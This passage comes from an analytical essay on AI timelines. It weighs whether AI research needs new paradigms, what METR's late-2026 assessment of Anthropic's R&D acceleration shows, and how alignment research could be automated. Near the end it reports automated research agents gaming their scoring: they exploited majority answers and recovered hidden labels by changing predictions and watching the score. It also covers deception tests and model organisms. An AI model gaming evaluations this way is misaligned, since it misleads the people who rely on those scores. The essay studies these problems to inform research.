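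Commenters have doubted whether the scale means much beyond the human range. At nine standard deviations the formula gives a taste of about 45, and one commenter did not know whether such a researcher's ideas would really be that much better. The modellers replied that the full model includes an upper limit on taste, and that a survey supported equal steps, though it had 12 respondents and could only cover human researchers.

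In the model, AI replaces every human whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average over everyone who remains. The same commenter objected that the best researchers set directions for the others, so they probably count for more than their share of the headcount. One of the modellers agreed that another method might be better and said they had not had time to add it. If most transformational ideas come from a handful of people, an AI could have better taste than almost everyone in the company without replacing that handful, and the company's taste would still rise smoothly in the model.

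Another commenter argued that researchers build up taste from experience of experiments, and that it becomes less reliable as their field moves away from those experiments. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, taste never falls. A change of paradigm would presumably reduce its reliability fastest, because the standards of good work would change too.

Small changes to taste can have very large effects late in the forecast. Let m now stand for the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let β measure how quickly improvements get harder to find. If nothing else changes, each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, this ratio is 0.87 when m = 1.25, so the doublings speed up, and 1.19 when m = 0.8, so they slow down. The forecasters call the accelerating case a "taste-only singularity". In December 2025, their median settings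 gave doublings that took 20% longer each time, but 38% of their simulations accelerated. A forecaster who cuts m by a third because AI may be worse at judging transformational ideas could remove this acceleration altogether.

So far the model has underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) estimated from a METR report that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. Leaving out a separate novelty bottleneck had therefore not made the model too optimistic up to that point. One of the update's simple methods extrapolates the recent rise in research taste linearly, so the new forecasts also depend on the taste scale.

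### A chance that the field needs a new paradigm

A bottleneck may also be a matter of luck. The present approach to AI may be enough, or researchers may have to wait for a different one, whose discovery nobody can schedule. In the December 2025 post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope, but the published model has no such term.

It is easy to write one. Let p be the probability that the programme needs a new paradigm, λ the number of suitable paradigms that arrive per year at the old pace of research, and k the factor by which AI speeds up their arrival. Then the chance that the programme is still waiting after t years is

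Chance of still waiting = p × e^(−kλt)

Take p = 0.4 and one arrival every ten years on average, so λ = 0.1.

| | Old pace (k = 1) | Three times the pace (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, if a paradigm is necessary | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| Average delay over all cases | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| Still waiting after 5 years | 24% | 9% |
| Still waiting after 10 years | 15% | 2% |

The median delay is zero in both columns because there is a 60% chance that no new paradigm is necessary. If a forecaster adds this term but publishes only a median date, the forecast will seem unchanged. The term affects only the later part of the distribution, which may matter a lot to someone deciding whether to start work that takes fifteen years.

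The hardest number to choose is k. If new paradigms come only from transformational ideas, and AI does not help with those, then k = 1 however fast other research goes. But if Kuhn was right that detailed normal science exposes anomalies, faster ordinary research should bring the next paradigm sooner. Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after automation dramatically speeds up AI research.

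A forecaster who cannot decide between two speeds should average the probabilities they give rather than the speeds themselves. If k = 1 and k = 3 are equally likely, the chance of still waiting after ten years is about 8%. Entering the average speed, k = 2, gives only 5%, because it leaves out the case in which AI doesn't help (k = 1).

Setting λ requires a decision about what counts as a paradigm. Kwa lists four things that AI companies have already scaled up: pretraining, training on human preferences, reinforcement learning for agents, and the computing power a model uses while it answers. If additions like these count, and one arrives every two years, then λ = 0.5 and the average delay is 0.8 years even without any help from AI. One could also argue that they don't count, because all four use the same broad kind of neural network and none replaced anything. The recent past would then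 contain no arrivals, and an assumed wait of ten years could be much too short.

### How far recombination can go

The formulas so far model ordinary research only by its speed. Economists have also modelled recombination itself, and their results suggest how much progress a machine could make by recombination alone.

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) starts from the number of possible pairs of ideas. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so the supply of combinations grows much faster than the stock of ideas. Successful combinations join the stock and can be paired in turn. Weitzman concluded that an economy would eventually have far more potential ideas than it could develop, and that growth would then depend on its capacity to develop them.

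For example, suppose 1% of pairs are useful and researchers can test 1,000 pairs a year. They will find about ten useful ideas a year whether they have 4,950 pairs to choose from or five million. If AI raises the number of tests to 100,000 a year, they will find about a thousand. In Weitzman's model, a machine that only recombines ideas could therefore speed up growth greatly if it also let researchers test more pairs, but it would help little where each test is a two-year clinical trial.

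In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones models how good the best combination of ingredients is likely to be. Each idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of n ingredients, so there are 2ⁿ recipes. Their values are random draws from a thin-tailed distribution, in which very good recipes are extremely rare. For an exponential distribution with an average value of 1, the best of M draws is worth about ln M + 0.58. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, the best of which is worth about 7.5. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, the best of which is worth about 14.4. Doubling the ingredients therefore gives about a thousand times as many recipes but only roughly doubles the value of the best one. Because that value grows roughly in proportion to n, steady exponential growth in the model requires the number of ingredients itself to grow exponentially.

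Both sides of the debate can use this result. An optimist can point out that adding one concept as an ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which raises the value of the best one by 0.69. Testing twice as many recipes raises it by the same amount, as long as there are enough recipes left to test. A machine that tests a thousand times as many recipes therefore makes up for about ten missing concepts.

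A pessimist can reply that the calculation assumes recipes with the new ingredient are no better on average than the old ones. Kekulé's ring, for example, did more than add one item to the list of possible molecules. If a new paradigm doubles the average value of a recipe, the value of the best of 1,024 recipes rises from 7.5 to 15, and researchers who stay in the old paradigm would have to test about two million recipes to match it.

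The result also depends on the tail being thin. If the chance of beating a value v falls only as 1/v², testing a thousand times as many recipes makes the best one about 32 times as good. Forecasters would need to know which kind of tail AI research has, and records such as the nanoGPT speedrun might help them find out. Brunborg's sudden sixfold improvement looks more like a draw from a heavy tail than from a thin one, but a single record isn't enough to tell.

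More recent economic models include AI directly in the search. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe science as a search through huge numbers of possible combinations of questions, ideas, designs and tests. AI helps with the search, mostly where data are plentiful, and people supply the judgement. The model multiplies the productivities of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them.

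Agrawal and colleagues stress that any stage can become a bottleneck, but multiplying the stages together gives a bottleneck only a mild effect. If AI makes design ten times more productive and doesn't change the other stages, the product also rises tenfold. If the stages instead took equal amounts of time and nobody could skip one, the same improvement would make science only 1.3 times faster. Someone who thinks AI can't find transformational questions would get very different forecasts from the two versions. Agrawal and colleagues also assume, without trying to show it, that human judgement will stay hard for AI for about the next ten years.

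*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that AI only interpolates. If researchers know what a drug does at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can work out the effect of 30 mg but not of 100 mg. The model places all questions along a line. The answer to a question is more uncertain the farther the question is from the nearest known answer, so between two known answers the uncertainty is greatest in the middle. AI answers questions within a certain range of what people already know.

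In Gans's model, scientists ignore a weak AI. If the AI is moderately good, they may choose less ambitious questions, so that their discoveries fall where AI can use them. If it is sufficiently powerful, they choose more novel questions than they would have without it. If this is right, the share s in the first formula is not fixed for a field, because AI changes which problems people work on. Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics would fit the case of moderately good AI, though Gans's model is about the incentives to produce useful answers and not about AI as a laboratory tool.

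Neither paper is much help with transformational novelty. Gans's model places questions on a line, where novelty is distance from what is known and every question anyone will ever ask already has a position. Nothing in the model represents a concept that makes a new question possible.

### Where the existing models leave novelty out

None of the main timeline models has a separate term for the kind of novelty that research needs. According to the AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain and when that much would be available. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE added a list of research tasks that AI takes over one by one. A forecaster could treat the last tasks as the transformational ones, but in these models they differ from the others only in needing more effective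 compute, so enough computing power always automates them eventually.

Cunningham and Shetty identify a more general reason for the omission. Most models describe the state of a technology with a single number, such as the efficiency of its software. In such a model, a hundred small adjustments leave the field in the same position as one deep idea that raises the number by the same amount. In the apple-picking model, the positions differ because the adjustments use up apples that agents could have picked. Even the AI Futures Model, which has a separate term for taste, feeds the results into one measure of software efficiency.

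Kwa's simpler model also leaves out research taste. He regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that programmers already do, and ignores the later kind. Novelty appears only in a caveat. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless governments or companies slow AI down or progress "hits a wall", which for him includes a lack of architectural breakthroughs.

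One can still use his equations to see what a permanent bottleneck would do. Research output in the model depends on labour raised to a small power, because computing power is the other input. A power of 0.2 is within his range. If AI could never do 10% of the tasks, labour would go at most ten times as far, and research output would rise by a factor of 10^0.2, or 1.6. If it could never do 1% of them, the factor would be 2.5. The limit on labour has changed tenfold and the limit on output by much less. In a field that is mainly short of computing power, then, a novelty bottleneck matters less than the simple formula suggests. (It would matter more if transformational ideas were a way of needing less computing power, which in AI research they often are.)

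Models of self-improvement tend to include novelty only implicitly, in the strength of a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI's gains feed back into research with how fast further progress gets harder. In that comparison, the need for a new concept would have to appear as a rise in difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a more capable AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without extra people or chips. They calculate that each additional point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and estimate from reports by AI engineers that the actual increase has been around 9%, though it seems to be rising.

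In a note about that work, METR (2026) calls the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model. A novelty bottleneck would act on this same link. The 9% comes from a period in which AI may have been finding improvements that need no new concepts. If those run out, the figure could fall even while the models keep improving, and a forecast that extended its recent rise would be badly wrong.

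A forecaster who adds novelty to one of these models should add it only once. Suppose a forecaster lowers the research speedup to 2.7 times the old pace because 30% of research needs transformational ideas, then caps the AI's taste because it can't judge such ideas, and then adds a 40% chance of waiting for a new paradigm. If all three adjustments come from the same doubt about AI, the forecaster has counted that doubt three times.

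## Estimating the effect on AI capabilities research

The formulas depend on how often new paradigms arrive (λ), what share of research consists of transformational steps (s) and how much AI speeds up the arrival of new paradigms (k). Capabilities research has the best evidence for estimating all three. Its past advances are well documented, and since November 2026 there has been an outside estimate of how much AI is speeding it up.

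### Two large changes and many small ones

In most areas of computing, algorithms have improved gradually. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote a review by Katja Grace that covered chess and Go programs, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem solver. Grace found mostly incremental improvements that followed a fairly smooth curve. She also warned that people tend to notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

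Progress in language models has been more uneven. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They took a small modern model, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together with the switch to a new kind of network, the improvements reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

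The new network was the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Its main predecessor was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to a computing budget typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they examined contributed a combined factor of 2.6.

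These factors multiply to roughly 3,400 (the published total is 3,360), so each one's contribution can be measured as its share of the total logarithm. The transformer accounts for 72%, Chinchilla scaling for 16%, and all the small changes together for 12%.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. If many small improvements account for that whole gap, the two large changes produced just over 70% of progress instead of 88%. Progress would still be very concentrated, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may likewise depend more on "fundamentally new architectures" than on refinements.

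### Grading the large changes

This seems to support the pessimists' second premise, that some steps need transformational ideas. But a large efficiency gain can come from any kind of novelty, so the changes need grading on the same four questions as the mathematical results. The study stops in 2023, so it omits the largest change since then, reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which developers use feedback from a verifier to train a model's written-out reasoning. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

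| Question | Transformer (2017) | Chinchilla scaling (2022) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the parts | Short: almost all came from earlier neural networks | None: a known kind of formula with better numbers | Short: companies already used reinforcement learning on language models |
| New concepts | Few | None | Few |
| Assumptions dropped | That a network for text must read it in order | That extra computing power should go mostly into larger models | That gains must come mainly from more pretraining |
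| Later work that depends on it | Almost all leading models | Most plans for large training runs | Almost all leading models |

The transformer's most important component, attention, lets a network weigh how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. Translation systems had used attention since 2014 alongside a network that read the words in sequence. The transformer kept attention and removed the sequential network. This rearranged known parts and dropped an assumption that most of the field shared, and almost everything since has depended on the result. It is reasonable to call the transformer transformational, since non-Euclidean geometry received similar grades. Chinchilla scaling was exploratory, even though it improved efficiency more than all the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured combined.

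Reinforcement learning for reasoning is an intermediate case. It introduced little that was new but had a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the effect was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

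If both the transformer and reasoning models count as new paradigms, the field has had two in the fourteen years since 2012, and λ is about 0.14 a year. If only the transformer counts, λ is about 0.07, so the 0.1 in the earlier example was a fair guess.

The agents that Prime Intellect tested on the nanoGPT speedrun routinely remove a component and test again, so they might well have proposed removing the sequential network, as the transformer did. They would have had more trouble finding out how good the idea was. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an improvement may look modest in a small test, and that some algorithms might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. An agent that judged every idea by a five-minute test would discard those algorithms. So even for the field's most transformational step, the difficulty of testing the idea may have been as much of an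 obstacle as the lack of a concept.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason to think that capabilities research can advance far without new concepts. Developers can train a system directly on the measures they use to judge it, so performance improves even where nobody has a mature theory of why. Practical and ethical limits prevent medical researchers from iterating on patients in this way.

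The dependence on scale also complicates any forecast that extrapolates from past progress in algorithms. If each transformer in a series is trained with more computing power than the last, and all include the same later improvement, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Their efficiency relative to a plain transformer stays constant, because the later improvement always doubles it. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from one 2017 idea, the transformer, whose advantage grows as companies buy more chips.

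This weakens both sides' arguments. It means progress can continue for years without a new paradigm, as long as computing power keeps growing. But an intelligence explosion is supposed to need only better software, and Cunningham and colleagues show that if algorithms help only at large scale, a sudden improvement in them will not have its full effect until companies have built enough computing power to use it.

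### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most direct evidence so far about AI's effect on research inside a company. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The baseline period already includes the arrival of the first reasoning models, so the doubling comes on top of that change.

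The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep.

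All this concerns well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and models are approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks. In another METR publication from the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

On where ideas come from, METR's findings are brief but useful. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though staff described "signs of life". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts what one researcher told METR. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more of them. That is an increase in throughput, and people may still be supplying most of the ideas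 worth testing. (Another member of staff thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.)

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the details of bottlenecks from the published version, along with most of the other evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR's team was also not unanimous about the main estimate, so the finding deserves some weight, but less than a result that others can check.

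Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but companies also use computing power to run experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it so that their ideas don't have to wait. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

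labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would make AI responsible for about 44% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli also arrives at less than half. The objection is a good one about how much credit AI deserves, but it matters less for the date if AI is the reason the extra computing power was worth buying. It does mean the acceleration could stop when the company can't get more chips.

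### What the companies report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. A straight line through the February and August figures would reach 100% in early 2028.

The 26% looks small beside the speed-up that some people infer from METR's report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training, and the growth in computing power did not speed up. If each used to contribute half, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labour and experiments. If these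 matter equally, tripling the rate takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first steps, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. But faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she settles on roughly ten.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure for how much faster the best internal model made them, averaging about 12 times in October. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. In July, Kwa (2026) had inferred that researchers must be more than twice as productive, because Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

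If Claude did 26% of the old work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, researchers would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To reach the factor of ten, they would also have to do the remaining 74% about 7.4 times as fast as before. That is possible if AI writes the code and runs the experiments in projects that people still lead. Most of the acceleration would then come from helping researchers, and relatively little from replacing them.

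By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When one model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

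Both statements could be true if the change was very recent, or if AI's help improved particular models without yet changing the long-run trend. The October report was backed by figures, so it is better evidence than a remark in an interview about new releases. Together with the factor of 1.4 for all developers, it suggests that Anthropic's experience may not be typical. However, the fastest company matters more than the average one when forecasting when the first company will automate its research.

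### Forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher

METR's report changed forecasts quickly. The AI Futures Project uses the term Superhuman AI Researcher for AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers. Until November, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of anyone on the project, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all the project's forecasters now expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

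Their starting point was the speed-up of 1.7 that they had inferred from METR's report. It agrees with a simple calculation, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. They then used several methods to get from there to a date:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
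| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI gives for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data from a single company, and all assume that recent trends will continue in some form, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The earliest date also depends on how the forecasters select the simulations. When they kept only those that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates, because runs with a fast jump to 1.7 had been over-represented.

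A novelty bottleneck would affect the taste methods first. In the typical simulation that matches METR's figure, AI had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company by September 2026. The Superhuman AI Researcher needs the taste of the best researchers, which is 3.1 standard deviations higher. If the best researchers are distinguished by sometimes changing a field's concepts, the trend might fail in the part of the scale that hasn't been observed. If AI's taste were capped at one standard deviation above the median, the Superhuman AI Researcher would never arrive, instead of arriving in 2027, even though the cap would fit everything observed by November.

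Cotra doesn't give a competing date in the same form, but she leans the same way. She argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, but noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

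Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Both milestones are broader than automating AI research, so the gap between him and the AI Futures Project is somewhat smaller than the dates suggest. Erdil has often emphasised that progress needs computing power and data as well as clever researchers, so someone could forecast a long wait for that reason while believing that AI will have all the ideas it needs.

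Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, expects a new paradigm to be necessary. He argued in 2025 that language models would level off before they could replace human researchers, and that human-level AI would come from methods closer to the way the brain learns. One of his reasons is that people built whole fields of knowledge that nobody had taught them, while language models learned most of what they understand from human writing. The autumn's mathematical results show that models can go well beyond that writing within an established field. But none of them clearly founded a new field, which is a different achievement, so they are weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument than they may seem. He also expects the new methods to advance very quickly once somebody finds them, so in his view the main uncertainty is when that will happen.

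Byrnes made his argument before the acceleration at Anthropic. If he is right, the acceleration is faster progress on an approach that will fall short, and it affects the date only to the extent that language models help people find the approach that is needed.

### Whether the easy gains are running out

Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, and outsiders know of no transformational idea from an AI system that contributed to this. Optimists will conclude that capabilities research doesn't need such ideas, but pessimists can answer that AI is using up the ordinary improvements and that research will need transformational ideas once those run out.

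The acceleration limits how much of recent research could have been slow, transformational steps. If such steps make up a share s of research and AI doesn't speed them up at all, the fixed-proportions formula caps the speed-up of researchers at 1/s. The largest possible s can therefore be calculated from the overall pace, using Cotra's assumptions that algorithms used to provide half of progress and that labour and experiments matter equally.

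| Overall pace if AI alone sped it up | Pace of progress in algorithms | Speed-up of researchers | Largest possible s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 11% |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 4% |

METR's central figure is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that 30% of day-to-day capabilities research is transformational. Someone who holds that view would have to accept that AI speeds up the transformational part too, or argue that the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. If Tadepalli's objection is right, AI's own contribution is about 1.5 or lower, which allows an s of 25% or more.

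However, this limit applies only to the work Anthropic did during the period METR measured. The transformer and reasoning models are two new paradigms in fourteen years. At that rate, the chance that any given year contains none is e^(−0.14), or 87%, and it is still 76% if everything happens twice as fast. Both sides should therefore have expected a year of quick progress without a new paradigm, and such a year is very weak evidence about whether one will be necessary before AI can replace the best researchers.

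The evidence should move forecasters more if they expected the bottleneck to appear early. Suppose a forecaster began the year with a 40% probability that a new paradigm is necessary, and a 30% probability that the pace would double if it is not. If they expected the bottleneck to appear late, they might have given the doubling a 20% chance even if a new paradigm is necessary, and their 40% should fall only to 31%. If they expected language models to stall by now, they might have given the doubling a 5% chance if a new paradigm is necessary, and their 40% should fall to 10%.

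METR reportedly saw no strong diminishing returns, which is some evidence against the idea that the easy gains are nearly gone. But this could change quickly, because in the apple-picking model frequent releases can hide the exhaustion of earlier gains. The acceleration of research is also compatible with a novelty bottleneck, and would make any such bottleneck arrive sooner. If the ordinary improvements would have lasted six years at the old pace, they will last three at twice the pace, and less if the pace keeps rising.

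### How the answer moves the date

A hypothetical forecaster broadly agrees with the AI Futures Project except about novelty. If no new paradigm is necessary, this forecaster gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 85% by the end of 2028 and 95% by the end of 2029. These percentages are illustrative, not the project's own. The forecaster then multiplies each one by the probability that the field is not still waiting for a new paradigm, which is 1 − p × e^(−kλt), where λ = 0.1 and t is counted from December 2026.

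| Assumption about a new paradigm | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not necessary | 50% | 85% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% likely to be necessary, AI doesn't help find it (k = 1) | 45% | 78% | 88% | 96% |
| 40% likely, AI triples the rate of discovery (k = 3) | 35% | 66% | 80% | 98% |
| 40% likely, AI doesn't help find it (k = 1) | 32% | 57% | 67% | 85% |

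Even in the last row, the median moves only from the end of 2027 to the second half of 2028. The date by which the forecaster is 90% confident moves much more, from 2029 to about 2040. The calculation favors short timelines because it assumes companies can use a paradigm as soon as somebody discovers it. It took years to get from the transformer to models that could write useful software, though AI would presumably shorten that work too.

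With k = 1, even a much higher p would not produce a median near Erdil's 2040 from novelty alone. The chance of still waiting after 14 years is p × 0.25, and even if a new paradigm is certain to be necessary (p = 1), the median wait is only seven years, until late 2033. A forecaster who wants a later median must therefore believe that paradigms arrive less often than once in ten years, that turning one into a working researcher takes a long time, or that something other than novelty causes the delay.

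The value of k deserves more attention than it gets. METR's interviews suggest that AI mainly helps researchers try more ideas, and the transformer's history suggests that the hardest part of a large advance may be testing it at scale. If human researchers supply the unusual ideas and AI lets them test ten times as many, new paradigms should arrive faster even if no AI system ever proposes one. The limit would then be the computing power for large tests, and Anthropic and its competitors are buying as much of that as they can.

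## Estimating the effect on AI alignment research

AI might fail to automate alignment research because the research needs concepts that nobody has yet, or because people can't tell whether the results are right. Forecasters easily confuse these two problems because both make alignment research look harder to automate than capabilities research, but a field can have either one without the other. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the example of relativity, a giant conceptual breakthrough that physicists could still test with mathematics and experiments. Conversely, a safety report that combines fifty routine experiments into one estimate of risk might contain no new concepts and still be very hard to check.

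Researchers who are stuck for lack of a concept usually know it, but those who lack a way to check their results may wrongly believe that they have succeeded. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are mainly worried about the second problem. They argue that automated research could persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

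### What a verifier could check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", a term he uses more loosely than Kuhn did, they rely on experiments and formal argument. In "conceptual research", they can only think about the question and argue. He places capabilities research in the first two groups and alignment research in all three.

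**Training a strong model from weak supervision** is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model labels some examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels, mistakes included. Researchers then calculate the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student would get if it had learned from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A program can calculate the PGR because the researchers have the correct labels, but it can't determine whether two small models are a good stand-in for a person and a superintelligence.

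**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model. If a researcher thinks a component causes a behaviour, a program can switch the component off and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers can also build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and test whether an interpretability tool finds it. But a tool that finds planted flaws might miss those that arise naturally.

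**Evaluation design** means building tests for problems such as deception. A verifier can check whether a test distinguishes flawed model organisms from sound models, but not whether a model that passes would behave well given a real opportunity to do harm, because nobody can safely run that experiment. Small mistakes can also ruin a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names its file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model it is being tested.

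In conceptual work, researchers ask what an aligned system would be, or what it means for software to have a goal. Lean could check a theorem about a formal definition of an agent, but not whether the definition fits the systems that companies build.

The research that most needs new concepts isn't always the hardest to check. A much better way to describe the parts of a neural network would be transformational, but experiments could show within days that it made better predictions. A safety report on a new model might need no new ideas, but its conclusion would depend on many judgements that no experiment settles.

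### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave AI agents alignment problems whose solutions could be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on weak supervision. The models being trained had to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

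The human baseline was fairly low, since the two researchers were adapting old methods and the agents worked for a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Their best method still did well on two other tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and to programming problems. A second method worked for mathematics but not for programming. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, which could have been due to chance. The team suspects that its way of reading the model's preferences was too crude.

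The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. Some recovered hidden labels by changing a single prediction and watching whether the score rose. The team had not predicted any of these tricks, and when it patched the environment, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

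A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten known failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes. The score for each failure came from three to five public benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden.

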